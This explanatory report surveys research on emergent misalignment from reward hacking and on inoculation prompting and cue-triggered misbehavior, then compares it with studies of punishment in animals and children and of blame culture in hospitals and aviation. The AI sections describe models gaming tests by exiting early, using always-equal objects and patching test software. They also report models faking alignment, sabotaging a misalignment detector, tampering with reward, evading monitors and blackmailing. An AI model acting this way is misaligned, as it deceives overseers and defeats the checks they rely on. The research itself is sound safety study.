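OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a less favorable result. The researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose well, and another copy on documents about systems that choose badly. They then trained both on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety examples. The documents still affected answers to questions close to their content, but made no consistent difference in realistic conversations or agent tasks. On some tests, the model trained on documents about bad choices did better.

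The good documents explained why the AI had acted as it did, so a stated reason is not always enough. Anthropic might have gotten better results because it used documents about a particular character, added examples of good conduct, and followed them with training that rewarded harmlessness.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) tests this more directly by adding fine-tuning examples that contradict the spec. Without these examples, midtraining and fine-tuning reduced Qwen2.5's rate of harmful actions to 6%. When 2% of the examples contradicted the spec, the rate rose to 31%, compared with 65% for a model without midtraining. At 20%, it reached 67%, the same as for the model without midtraining. Qwen3 returned to its original rate only when 80% of the examples contradicted the spec.

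## What did safety training do to a model that had learned to cheat?

In most of the experiments described so far, broad misbehavior began with examples that researchers had written to be harmful. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025 by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, reported broad misbehavior that began with a model cheating on coding tasks. The team then tried several remedies, as a developer might after discovering that a training run had rewarded cheating.

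### How the cheating spread

The researchers first made sure that the model knew how to cheat. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, rebuilt the experiment at UK AISI and describe the two methods Anthropic used. One was to explain the hacks in the prompt. The other was to train the model on synthetic documents about them, in the style of ordinary pretraining text. There were three hacks:

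- ending the program with a success code before the tests run
- returning an object that counts as equal to anything the test compares it with
- changing the testing software so that it reports a pass

The model then went through reinforcement learning in programming environments from Anthropic's own training, where these hacks worked, and it learned to use them. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* (2025) reports that the model also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary criminals and pretend to be aligned, although nobody had trained or instructed it to deceive. When researchers asked about its goals, it reasoned privately that its real aim was to hack Anthropic's servers, then made up a harmless answer about wanting to help people. When they asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it deliberately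 produced a weak tool for detecting misalignment.

This is emergent misalignment, except that the model learned to cheat instead of being trained on a narrow set of bad examples. The documents alone did not make Anthropic's model misaligned, which suggests that the reinforcement learning did.

### Safety training on conversations

Anthropic first tried reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method that rewards the kinds of answers people prefer, using prompts that resembled ordinary chat. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that misalignment fell to zero on tests that also resembled chat. On agentic tests, where the model works through a task with tools, misalignment remained at up to 70% of its original rate.

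This is conditional suppression, since the misbehavior stopped only in conversation. It isn't concealment, because the agentic tests still detected it.

The model had already shown that it could reason about appearing aligned, so it might have behaved well in chat deliberately to appear aligned. But the result could also have occurred without deliberate concealment, because the safety prompts, as in *Sleeper Agents*, didn't cover the situations where the model misbehaved. *Sleeper Agents* planted the condition for misbehavior on purpose, whereas here it arose because the safety prompts differed from the cheating tasks.

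### Stopping the cheating itself

A developer can also target the cheating itself, by penalizing it or making it impossible. Golechha and colleagues trained some models with the hacks disabled but everything else the same. Their 32-billion-weight Olmo model became significantly more misaligned when the hacks worked than when they didn't. The difference was less clear for the 7-billion-weight version, which drifted slightly toward misalignment even with the hacks disabled. Preventing the cheating from the start seems to prevent much of the resulting harm. A penalty that stops the cheating early enough should have the same benefit, but a penalty applied after the model has learned to cheat also has to undo the wider misbehavior.

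ITmedia (2026), a Japanese technology publication, reports that Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking while training Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026 and undid the training by going back to a version from three days earlier. In April, the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month and reviewed them, finding problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks or configuration errors in more than 10%.

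Going back to earlier weights discards whatever the model has since learned from cheating, and it doesn't reward the model for escaping a detector. But it works only if somebody notices the cheating, and the model may find the same hack again unless the developer fixes the task. Some cheating will probably go unnoticed in a large training run, and Anthropic's next remedy was meant for that case.

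### Permission to cheat

One remedy was inoculation prompting. During training, the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) said that reward hacking was acceptable, and the researchers removed that line for their tests. The model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment on other tests fell by 75% to 90%, according to Dubiński and colleagues. Prompts that sternly prohibited hacking had the opposite effect, and models that learned to hack anyway were far more misaligned than those given permission.

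Anthropic's explanation is that the model learned from its pretraining data to associate cheating with bad character. If it cheats against instructions, training strengthens a rule-breaking character that also lies and sabotages. If cheating is allowed, it implies nothing about the model's character. Similarly, in the insecure-code experiments, a legitimate reason for writing the flawed code seemed to prevent broad misalignment.

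The result with warnings raises a concern about detectors that catch most cheating but miss some. Penalizing only what they catch could leave a model in a similar position, cheating successfully even though its training otherwise discourages it. But Anthropic's warnings were instructions rather than penalties, so the study doesn't establish that such penalties make the remaining cheating more harmful.

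*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) offers a simpler account that doesn't involve character. It assumes that training pushes a behavior up to whatever level the reward favors. If a prompt already produces nearly that level, training has little left to change. The numbers below are invented for a case where the reward favors cheating on 95% of attempts and any change made with the prompt carries over fully to situations without it.

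| Prompt during training | Cheating before training | Increase from training | Cheating afterwards, without the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 90 points | 95% |
| Mild permission | 25% | 70 points | 75% |
| Direct request to cheat | 85% | 10 points | 15% |

On this account, a prompt that brings out the behavior more strongly before training should protect better, and Wichers and colleagues found that it does. A developer can therefore compare many candidate prompts using little compute before starting a training run. But *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which proposes an alternative to these prompts, found that the prompts often failed to bring out the bad behavior at all, perhaps because the untrained model refused. Asking for "a villainous and wicked advisor" worked better.

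Neither account describes the model losing its ability to cheat or its disposition to seek the reward. Inoculation is meant to contain the effects of cheating, but the model has still practiced cheating. According to The Decoder, Anthropic uses the technique in training Claude as a backstop against hacks it fails to detect.

### Misbehavior that waits for a cue

A third, less encouraging account is that the model may learn to misbehave when the inoculation prompt is present and behave well when it is absent, so that the prompt works like a backdoor trigger. Tan and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found signs of this. They trained a model on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model behaved well with no system prompt, but "You are evil" easily brought back the broad misalignment. "You write insecure code" also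 brought it back to some degree, as did even a prompt saying that the model writes secure code.

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether other common fixes leave the same kind of condition behind. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, applied a fix, and asked the eight questions from the original work on emergent misalignment. They then repeated the questions with a cue from the training data. The cue was an instruction to format the answer as a Python string for the first three rows of the table, and a note saying that the answer was for a class for the last row.

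| Fix | Model | Misaligned answers, no cue | With a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing 20% insecure code with 80% good conversations | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| The same mixture | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Training on 10,000 good conversations afterwards | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Requests that give an educational reason for the code | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The last row changes the interpretation of the original insecure-code study, where the model trained on educational requests appeared to stay aligned. GPT-4.1 did have some misalignment, but it appeared only when the prompt resembled the training data. GPT-4o showed very little (0.3%).

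Mixing in good data mostly hid the problem rather than removing it. Models trained on as much as 90% insecure code still looked aligned on the ordinary questions. In a variant, one in five recipes in the training data contained poison, and those were always fish recipes. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was for fishing.

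Training on good conversations after the bad training worked far better. The cue still raised the rate of misbehavior about tenfold, but only to 0.41%, and Dubiński and colleagues found the remaining misbehavior in two of the eight questions. Ordinary conversations without the cue had removed nearly all of the misbehavior, whereas 70% could remain in Anthropic's study. One possible reason is that Anthropic's model learned to cheat over a long course of reinforcement learning, while a few thousand examples of insecure code may leave a shallower tendency.

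Inoculation had the least predictable triggers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, requested in an unusual format. The inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When asked for their name in that format, models trained without inoculation said "Hitler" 31% of the time, while most inoculated models rarely or never did. But when the researchers restored the inoculation prompt, the rate rose to nearly 100%, higher than without inoculation. The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" produced rates from 0% to 90% across training runs, and an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back.

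A second inoculation prompt, about giving the kind of answer a well-known 20th-century person might give, contained the persona much better. It suppressed the persona in every run, and only prompts very close to the original revived it. The wording of the prompt can evidently make a large difference, but two prompts are too few to tell which wordings are safe.

An obvious improvement would be an inoculation phrase that no ordinary prompt resembles. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried this with an invented token marking the training context as quarantined, then trained the model on risky advice. Prompts that resembled the training prompt, such as one placing the assistant "in quarantine mode", still increased misalignment. Negating the inoculation prompt often failed to stop the misaligned behavior, though the size of the effect varied widely between runs. Before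 the risky-advice training, the same cues had made no difference.

The developer knows the inoculation prompt, an advantage over the sleeper-agent problem, where the trigger is unknown. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) proposes a repair that uses this knowledge. The developer collects the model's good answers without the inoculation prompt, then trains the model to give the same answers with it. This covers the known prompt easily, but paraphrases and apparently unrelated prompts are harder to cover because the developer would have to think of testing them.

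### Why inoculation may work better in Anthropic's setting

Dubiński and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, mostly on answers another model had written. Anthropic used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own attempts while it sees the inoculation prompt. To approximate this, Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write false trivia answers under an inoculation prompt and then trained it on those answers. When they restored that exact prompt, 11.6% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Milder or opposite prompts no longer had any effect. The advantage isn't reliable, though, because in a similar test, training on self-written data helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

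Anthropic's models also reasoned in writing before they answered. When Dubiński and colleagues included written reasoning in DeepSeek's training data, the rate with the exact inoculation prompt was 3.1%, compared with 18.4% in an earlier experiment without the reasoning. The reasoning may help because it states an innocent explanation each time, such as that the user wants a wrong answer. But the rate was still only 6.3% when the researchers removed the reasoning and kept just the empty markers around it, so the format may matter more than the explanation.

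Anthropic's results support the distinction. When its researchers took finished cheating attempts, rewrote the prompts to permit hacking and fine-tuned a model on them, the model still became misaligned, especially on agentic tests. To prevent this, permission apparently has to be in the prompt when the model decides to cheat. Dubiński and colleagues also suggest that cheating on a test is less strongly linked to evil in the pretraining data than imitating Hitler is, so the prompt has a weaker association to counteract.

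None of this rules out a hidden condition that triggers misbehavior in the production models. Anthropic measured the 75% to 90% reduction without the inoculation prompt, and in the other experiments the models misbehaved most when that prompt was restored. Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning.

### An attempt to repeat the study

Golechha and colleagues used four open models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families, with the same three hacks. When the prompt described the hacks and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat in most settings. When the models knew about the hacks only from documents, the two Olmo models learned to cheat but the two GPT-OSS models did not.

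Learning to cheat led to misalignment less consistently than in Anthropic's study. In the four Olmo runs where the model learned to cheat from documents, the average rate across the misalignment tests ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Most of the increase came from one test, in which the model has a chance to frame a colleague and the rate was between 15% and 65%. Golechha and colleagues also replaced Anthropic's graders with a stricter one, because the originals had counted gibberish and confused answers from small models as misaligned, so the two studies' rates aren't directly comparable.

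Golechha and colleagues tried six prompts, ranging from a ban on hacking to a request for it, with one training run each. The model learned to cheat under all six, and learned fastest when asked to. But on two of the tests, framing a colleague and disrupting a monitor, misalignment was highest under inoculation prompts, the opposite of what Anthropic found. Single runs of a 7-billion-parameter model are weak evidence against the technique. They suspect that open models may associate cheating with wrongdoing less strongly than Claude does. If that's right, permission to cheat would have less of an association to break.

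An unexpected form of concealment also appeared in runs that included the usual penalty for departing from a reference model. In these runs, the model more often wrote reasoning about solving the problem honestly and then cheated anyway than in runs without the penalty, even though no detector was reading the reasoning. The penalty may have kept the reasoning close to its original style while the reward changed the answer, but the comparison rests on a few runs.

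### How far the result applies

Critics can object that Anthropic told the model how to cheat. The model might not have found the hacks on its own, and the documents describing them could have changed more than its knowledge. Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025), in preliminary work at Anthropic, found that training on documents that only discuss Claude's tendency to reward hack can increase or decrease its reward hacking. In the UK AISI replication, documents alone made two of the four models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning. Golechha and colleagues reply that text about reward hacking could easily enter real pretraining data, and may already be there.

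The objection applies more strongly to the study's account of how misalignment starts than to its results on safety training, which began with an already misaligned model. Anthropic has since published a follow-up with a less artificial setup, *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a large Claude model on 80 production environments they knew to be hackable. This model, mentioned earlier, misbehaved on graded tasks and seemed normal elsewhere. In simulations it carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, tampered with its own reward and tried to get around safety monitoring. Before this training, the model never carried out such cyberattacks.

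The follow-up also bears on the objection that the original hacks were too blatant. Ending a program before its tests run is plainly cheating, and a model might infer less about its character from a hack that looks like a reasonable shortcut. Golechha and colleagues separately argue that three simple hacks are easy to memorize, so a wider variety might force the model to learn a general habit of seeking reward and make it more misaligned. Qi and colleagues used 80 environments and found severe but narrower misbehavior. Their model pursued high scores, but they found no evidence of self-preservation or sabotage of research. Variety may therefore strengthen reward seeking without producing the hostile character seen in the first study, though the two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause.

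The objection with the most support is that Anthropic's safety training was too narrow. If the agentic tests revealed misbehavior that the chat prompts had missed, adding agentic tasks to the training might have corrected it. Kutasov and colleagues traced the blackmail by Claude 4 models to the same shortage of tool-using tasks in safety training. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) reports that after Anthropic changed its methods, several later Claude models never blackmailed anyone on the original test. Anthropic cautioned that those models might have known about the test and that a good score didn't guarantee safe behavior in other situations.

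Broader training would also have to cover less obvious differences than the one between chat and tool use. Qi and colleagues' model behaved differently depending on whether a grader was visible, and they say its misalignment was very hard to detect with ordinary behavioral tests. Now that this condition is known, a developer could add visible graders to both training and tests, but the examples of fishing trips and Python strings suggest that other conditions may be much harder to guess.

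## What does punishment do to behavior in animals and people?

Decades before language models existed, psychologists disagreed about whether punishment weakens a habit or only suppresses it. Their experiments, mostly on rats, seemed to support both answers.

### Why some punished habits came back

In a typical experiment, a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter punishes the presses for a while, then stops and counts how often the rat keeps pressing. B. F. Skinner did this in 1938 with a lever that slapped the rat's paw. He also stopped the food, a procedure called extinction, so even an unpunished rat would eventually have stopped pressing. *Punishment* (Solomon, 1964) reports that the slaps slowed the pressing for a time, but it then rose above the usual rate for extinction, and the rats made as many presses in total as they would have without the slaps.

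William Estes suspected that a slap was too mild to settle the question, so he used electric shocks. *Outline of a Theory of Punishment* (Estes, 1967) describes one of his experiments from 1944. Three groups of rats learned to press a bar that gave food at most once every four minutes. Two groups trained for one hour and the third for five. Estes then stopped the food for all the rats. For 40 minutes, he shocked each rat in the five-hour group and one of the one-hour groups each time it pressed the bar. On each of the next four days, all the rats had an hour with the bar, without food or shocks.

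The unpunished rats pressed less each day. The punished rats at first pressed less than the unpunished rats, but their pressing then recovered. Punished rats with one hour of training caught up with the unpunished rats, and those with five hours overtook them. If punishment had simply sped up extinction, their pressing should have kept falling. Stronger shocks and longer periods of punishment suppressed pressing more, and for longer.

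In 1966, the psychologists Nathan Azrin and William Holz argued that punishment can have lasting effects if it is intense, immediate and consistent. Solomon had already reviewed similar evidence on intensity from rats, cats and dogs. As the shock rises from about 0.1 to 4 milliamperes, its effect changes from arousal alone to suppression of the punished behavior with full recovery, then suppression with partial recovery, and finally complete suppression with no observable recovery. In *Punishment Inhibits an Instrumental Response in Hooded Rats* (1962), punished rats that had gone 23 hours without food stopped pressing a bar to get it and did not resume for two weeks. When the experimenters withheld food for 47 and then 71 hours, only one of the four rats started pressing again.

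The strength of the punishment therefore explains much of the disagreement. Skinner's slap was very mild, and even Estes found that prolonged, severe punishment delayed recovery indefinitely. But lasting suppression doesn't prove that a habit is gone. The rat that resumed pressing when it was hungrier had evidently kept the ability and some tendency to press. Solomon adds that it is hard to say what evidence could distinguish a weakened habit from one displaced by a competing response.

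### Giving the animal something else to do

A milder punishment can also have lasting effects if the animal has another way to get what it wants. Solomon describes an experiment by Whiting and Mowrer (1943), who rewarded rats for taking one route to food and then punished them for taking it. When the rats stopped, the experimenters opened a new route that also led to food, and the rats never used the old one again. In most of the experiments where suppression was temporary, the animals had no such alternative and had to either risk a shock or go hungry.

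Holz, Azrin and Ulrich (1963), in *Punishment of temporally spaced responding*, studied a case where the alternative to responding was to wait. Pigeons earned food only if they waited a fixed period between responses. The birds responded too often, and punishing every response slowed them down, so they earned more food.

Punishment works less well the longer it comes after the act. A shock that starts weak and grows stronger also tends to work less well than one that is strong from the start, because animals adapt to it. Consistency matters because, if the animal still gets food for its presses, each unpunished press is simply rewarded. In the economic theory of deterrence, a heavy fine can make up for a low chance of conviction, but this assumes that the offender knows the size of the fine and the chance of conviction, whereas a rat has to learn how strong and how likely the shock is from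 its own presses.

Rewarding an alternative can also make punishment suppress a behavior too strongly. In preliminary observations in Solomon's laboratory, experimenters swatted puppies for eating horsemeat and rewarded them for eating pellets. When given only horsemeat, the puppies would starve rather than eat it.

### Punishment as a cue

Estes's shocks began when the food stopped, so his rats could have learned that a shock meant no food was available. According to Shahan, Sutton and colleagues (2023), Azrin and Holz suggested this explanation for Estes's result. In this account, the rats started pressing again after the shocks ended because they no longer had a signal that pressing was useless.

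Estes had considered a related idea, that rats resumed pressing when the shocks stopped because the situation was again more like the one in which they had learned to press, without shocks. He rejected it because it implied that rats should recover relatively more after stronger shocks, and they recovered less. But stronger shocks also cause more fear, so a shock could work as both a signal and a deterrent.

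Punishment can even increase a behavior if it signals food. Solomon reports that animals used to getting shocks together with food can respond more when shocked during extinction. The order of shock and food also matters. Cats that were shocked while eating became afraid and could starve themselves after a few repetitions. When the shock came first and signaled that food was available, cats might begin eating within five seconds. *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment* notes that many rodent experiments accidentally put the shock first, because it arrives immediately and the animal eats afterwards. This can make the shock less unpleasant and the punishment less effective.

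Other things present during punishment can become cues too. In another of Estes's experiments, rats were punished for pressing a lever for ten minutes. Some of them then spent two hours in the box with the lever removed. When the lever returned, these rats went back to pressing much sooner than the others. They had not practiced pressing, so they had probably become less afraid of the box. Estes also found that shocks unrelated to anything the rat did could suppress pressing in a similar way. Fear of the box can't be the whole explanation, since Church (1963) reviewed the evidence and concluded that shocks suppress a response more when they depend on it.

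Punished behavior can stop when the cue is present and return when it is absent. House training relies on this, because the owner wants the dog to stop urinating indoors but continue outdoors. But if the cue is a person, the behavior can return when that person leaves. A dog punished for climbing on the sofa, for example, may stay off it only while its owner is in the room.

### Renewal in a different place

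Researchers test whether punishment suppresses a behavior only in the place where it was punished by looking for the behavior somewhere else. They call its return renewal. In *Reduced alcohol‐seeking in male offspring of sires exposed to alcohol self‐administration*, rats that had learned to press a lever for alcohol moved to a different box. The lever still gave them alcohol there, but half of the rewarded presses, chosen at random, also brought a foot shock. The experimenters made the shock stronger each session, for up to six days. They then tested the rats in both boxes without alcohol or shocks.

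Several teams, including Bouton and Schepers (2015), have found renewal after punishment. According to *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment*, animals seek the reward again when they return to the place where they first learned to get it. The boxes in such experiments can differ in location, smell, appearance and the feel of the floor.

The usual explanation is that punishment adds new learning without erasing the old. In a hypothetical example, a rat presses a lever 20 times a minute in both box A and box B, until punishment in box B reduces its rate there to 2. If punishment erased the habit, the rat should also press about twice a minute in box A. But it may instead have learned to hold back in box B. If a third of that restraint carries over to box A, the rat will press 14 times a minute there. The rate in box B is the same in both cases, so observing the rat there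 can't show whether the habit was erased.

Most of the evidence for this explanation comes from the many experiments on renewal after extinction. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes extinction as context-specific inhibition of the response. In punishment, there is another reason for the old learning to survive. During extinction, the animal learns that pressing no longer brings food, whereas a punished animal often still gets the food and learns only that pressing also has an unpleasant consequence.

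Some older experiments suggested that habits learned through reward generally spread to new places more easily than the fear that suppresses them. Solomon describes rats that learned to run down an alley for food and stopped completely after shocks, but ran again in a similar alley. He thought the comparison was unfair because the rats had practiced a whole sequence of running toward the food, while the shock usually came near the end and required no particular response. He predicted that if rats also had to run all the way back to escape the shock, avoidance would spread about as far as approach. On that view, a correction may spread less to new places partly because the animal practiced the corrected behavior less than the original one.

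### Punishment and lying in children

Children, unlike rats, can respond to punishment by lying about what they did. Researchers often test this by telling a child not to look at a toy, leaving the room, and later asking whether the child peeked. *Moral Stories Can Promote Honesty in Chinese Young Children* cites research in which about 35% of three-year-olds and 90% of five-year-olds lied to hide that they had broken the rule. Children lie more as they get better at controlling themselves and understanding other people's minds, so a young child's honesty may partly reflect a lack of skill.

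Talwar and Lee (2011) used such a test with three- and four-year-olds at two West African schools, one of which relied on harsh physical punishment. Most children at both schools peeked, but those at the punitive school were more likely to lie about it and better at keeping up the lie when the experimenter asked further questions.

This was a natural experiment, so the researchers did not assign the children to schools. Families who choose a punitive school may also be stricter at home, and with only one school of each kind, any other difference between the schools could explain the result.

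A later experiment by Talwar, Arruda and Yachison (2015) gives better evidence about cause, because the researchers varied whether children aged four to eight expected punishment. They also tested two appeals to honesty. Hearing that the adult would be pleased if they told the truth made children more honest overall. Children who instead heard that they would be pleased with themselves lied less when they did not expect punishment than when they did.

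Studies of older children mostly report correlations. In *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors* (Prodan, Moldovan and colleagues, 2022), 196 children aged 9 to 11 played a trivia game in which they could cheat. Children with rejecting parents were more likely to lie, and so were children who better understood that people can interpret the same thing differently. Rejection may encourage lying, but parents may also become colder toward a child who often lies.

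Punishing a child for lying about misbehavior, as well as for the misbehavior itself, doesn't necessarily stop the lying. A lie told to escape punishment is a kind of avoidance, and punishing avoidance can strengthen it. Solomon describes an experiment in which some rats learned to run to avoid a shock and others to avoid a loud horn. The experimenter then punished them for running. Rats punished with the same thing they had learned to avoid took longer to stop running than rats punished with something else. It isn't known whether lying works the same way, but a frightened child who expects more of the same punishment for admitting a lie has a reason to keep lying.

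### Mild and severe threats

*Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior* (Aronson and Carlsmith, 1963) tested whether a mild threat works better than a severe one at getting children to follow a rule when nobody is there to enforce it. At a Harvard preschool, 22 children ranked five toys by choosing between them in pairs. The experimenter then put each child's second favorite on a table and told the child not to play with it while he was away. In the mild condition, he said he would be annoyed if the child disobeyed. In the severe condition, he said he would be very angry, take all his toys home and never come back.

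The experimenter watched for ten minutes through a one-way mirror. No child played with the toy in either condition, so both threats worked equally well at the time. The children then ranked the toys again. Each child went through both conditions about 45 days apart, half of them in each order. Half of the children later went through a third condition, in which the experimenter took the toy with him.

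| Condition | Ranked the toy higher | No change | Ranked it lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild threat | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Severe threat | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| No threat, toy removed | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| About 45 days after a mild threat | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| About 45 days after a severe threat | 3 | 6 | 2 |

Children also wanted the toy more in the third condition, which had no threat, so the severe threat did not cause the increase. The mild threat made some children like the toy less. Aronson and Carlsmith explain this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two beliefs that don't fit together. A child who avoids a toy because an adult might be annoyed has a weaker reason than a child facing a severe threat, and may resolve the conflict by deciding that the toy isn't much fun.

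After 45 days the difference was in the same direction but was not statistically significant, with only 11 children in each group. Freedman's *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance* (1965) tested behavior instead of rankings. Several weeks after the threat, when it no longer applied, children got another chance to play with the forbidden toy. Those who had resisted under a mild threat were less likely to play with it than those who had resisted under a severe one. The textbook chapter *Changing attitudes by changing behavior* gives a different explanation, that children work out how much they like a toy partly by observing their own behavior.

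The best modern test is of dissonance theory itself, and it used adults. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis and Sleegers, 2024), laboratories in 19 countries asked almost 5,000 participants to write an essay. Some wrote in favor of a policy they opposed, such as higher tuition fees (Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, *Cognitive Dissonance*). The theory predicted that they would change their minds more if they felt free to refuse. Writing the essay shifted their opinions by about one point on a nine-point scale, but the shift was about the same whether or not the researchers had stressed that they were free to refuse.

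This weakens the theory behind the toy studies more than the studies themselves. People's opinions did follow their behavior, but freedom to refuse, which researchers had long considered necessary, made no difference. The toy studies varied the size of a threat instead of that freedom. Their samples were small, though, which is a good reason not to rely on them heavily. At most, they suggest that once a threat is strong enough to stop a behavior, making it stronger may not help the child accept the rule.

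### How far the comparison with model training goes

The comparison between animals and AI models holds best when suppression depends on context. A rat punished for a habit in one box can still show it in another. Similarly, an Anthropic model that had learned to cheat remained misaligned on agentic tasks after safety training on conversations.

The comparison between animal punishment and model training fails where animal punishment depends on fear or pain. A rat's fear can fade once the shocks stop, and the habit then recovers. A penalty in model training works whether or not the model feels anything. The model's weights also stay the same until somebody changes them, so it has nothing that fades on its own as fear does, although further training can bring a behavior back.

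Training also changes the weights that produce the behavior, while an experimenter can only arrange a rat's experiences. A developer therefore has a better chance of removing a habit completely, and can repeat a correction in thousands of different situations. But the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* survived safety training, so changing the weights doesn't guarantee removal.

The studies of children are harder to apply to models. A child hears a threat before acting and can think about how to avoid the punishment, while a penalty changes a model without giving it any information. The closest equivalent to a threat is a warning in the prompt, or documents that describe the monitor, like those that helped gpt-oss-120b learn to evade a monitor faster. The evidence on lying is therefore more relevant to models that know how their developers check them than to models that are only penalized.

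## What do blame and immunity do to error reporting in organizations?

Hospitals and airlines learn of many mistakes only because the people involved choose to report them. Staff who expect blame may make fewer mistakes or report fewer of them, and either change lowers the number on record.

### More recorded errors in better-led hospital units

Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, expected hospital units with better leaders and working relationships to have fewer drug errors, because many people handle each prescription and good teamwork should help them catch mistakes. In one case, an evening nurse found a bag of lidocaine hanging where a heart surgery patient should have had heparin, which prevents blood clots. At least six professionals had shared responsibility for that patient since the prescription.

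The study covered eight randomly chosen units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators counted drug errors by reading patient charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential written reports. The units' error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days. Edmondson separately surveyed nurses, doctors and pharmacists about their units, and 159 of 289 replied.

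Contrary to what she expected, error rates were higher in units whose staff rated the nurse manager's coaching more highly (a correlation of 0.74) and in units whose staff thought the unit performed well (0.76).

Edmondson's explanation is that a detected error rate depends on how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. Suppose one unit makes 30 errors and 80% are detected, while another makes 40 and 30% are detected. The first unit records 24 errors and the second only 12, although the first is safer.

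To separate the two influences, she split the errors by how the investigators had found them.

| How the errors came to light | Correlation with the manager's coaching | Correlation with how well the manager set direction |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reports only | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Also found in patient charts | 0.31 | 0.41 |

Only the correlations in the first row were statistically significant. Leadership was therefore most closely linked to the errors that investigators would have missed if staff had kept quiet. Leadership was unrelated to drug reactions that involved no human error, which makes it less likely that the better-led units had sicker patients or used riskier drugs.

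A second researcher, who had seen neither the survey nor the error counts, observed all eight units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. With one exception, his ranking closely matched the error rates. A nurse in the most authoritarian unit, who had hurt a patient, said the manager made her feel "on trial". Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* adds that managers in the punitive units tended to wear business suits, while those in the more open units often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes.

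Edmondson's study covered only eight units, so one unusual unit could change a correlation a great deal. Answers to the survey's direct questions about willingness to report errors showed the same pattern, but it was not statistically significant. She also acknowledges that her data can't show that open units make fewer errors. If they did, the errors found in charts should have been rarer in those units, and they weren't.

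Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, defines psychological safety as a shared belief that a team is safe for interpersonal risks, such as admitting an error or asking for help, and distinguishes it from permissiveness. Even without formal punishment, people may stay silent about mistakes because they worry about looking incompetent to whoever decides on promotions. Among 51 teams at a manufacturing company, those with more psychological safety discussed errors and sought feedback more often, which seemed to explain why they performed better. But the data are correlational, and performing well may also make it easier for a team to talk about its mistakes.

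### Drawing a line between error and recklessness

In a blame culture, an organization treats an error mainly as somebody's fault and punishes that person. Many organizations reacted against this in the 1990s by promising not to blame anyone. The psychologist James Reason argued that this went too far because it ignored people who knowingly and repeatedly did dangerous things. He preferred a "just culture", in which people trust that they can report safety problems but also know which conduct is unacceptable.

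GAIN Working Group E's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide from an international aviation safety network, uses four categories from David Marx, another writer on just culture.

| Conduct | State of mind | Usual response in a just culture |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | The person did not intend the bad outcome | No punishment |
| Negligence | The person overlooked a risk they should have noticed | No punishment, perhaps retraining |
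| Recklessness | The person saw an unjustified risk and took it | Discipline |
| Intentional violation | The person foresaw the result and went ahead | Discipline or prosecution |

Marx bases discipline on the risk a person knowingly took, not on how much harm followed. By this standard, two nurses who make the same slip are equally blameless even if only one patient is hurt. An organization that punishes by outcome would treat them differently, although neither could control what happened after the slip.

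Negligence is the hardest category. A commentary on the American Law Institute's model criminal code argues that people who know they may be punished for carelessness have an extra reason to think before acting. The legal scholars Robinson and Grall reply that a person who is unaware of a risk is arguably neither blameworthy nor deterrable. Both claims could be partly true, since the threat of punishment can make people generally more careful without preventing a particular lapse.

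Even a deliberate violation may not be the worker's fault. Some procedures are unworkable, and managers enforce some rules only after an accident and otherwise expect staff to break them. Reason therefore proposed a substitution test of whether an equally competent and well-motivated colleague might have done the same thing. If so, the person is probably blameless and the organization should look for a fault in its own system. He reported that aviation organizations that had sorted cases this way judged only about 10% of the actions behind bad events to be culpable.

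### Who draws the line

The workers being judged may not trust whoever applies these categories. GAIN Working Group E suggests a panel with members from safety, operations, management and human resources, and the substitution test relies on the person's peers. Even so, managers and staff can see the same organization very differently. *AeroSafetyWorld* (2007), the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, reported conflicting accounts from two sides, each with an interest in its answer. A senior official of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, said its air traffic organization had a very strong safety culture, while a representative of the controllers' union said it practiced "a blame and punishment culture".

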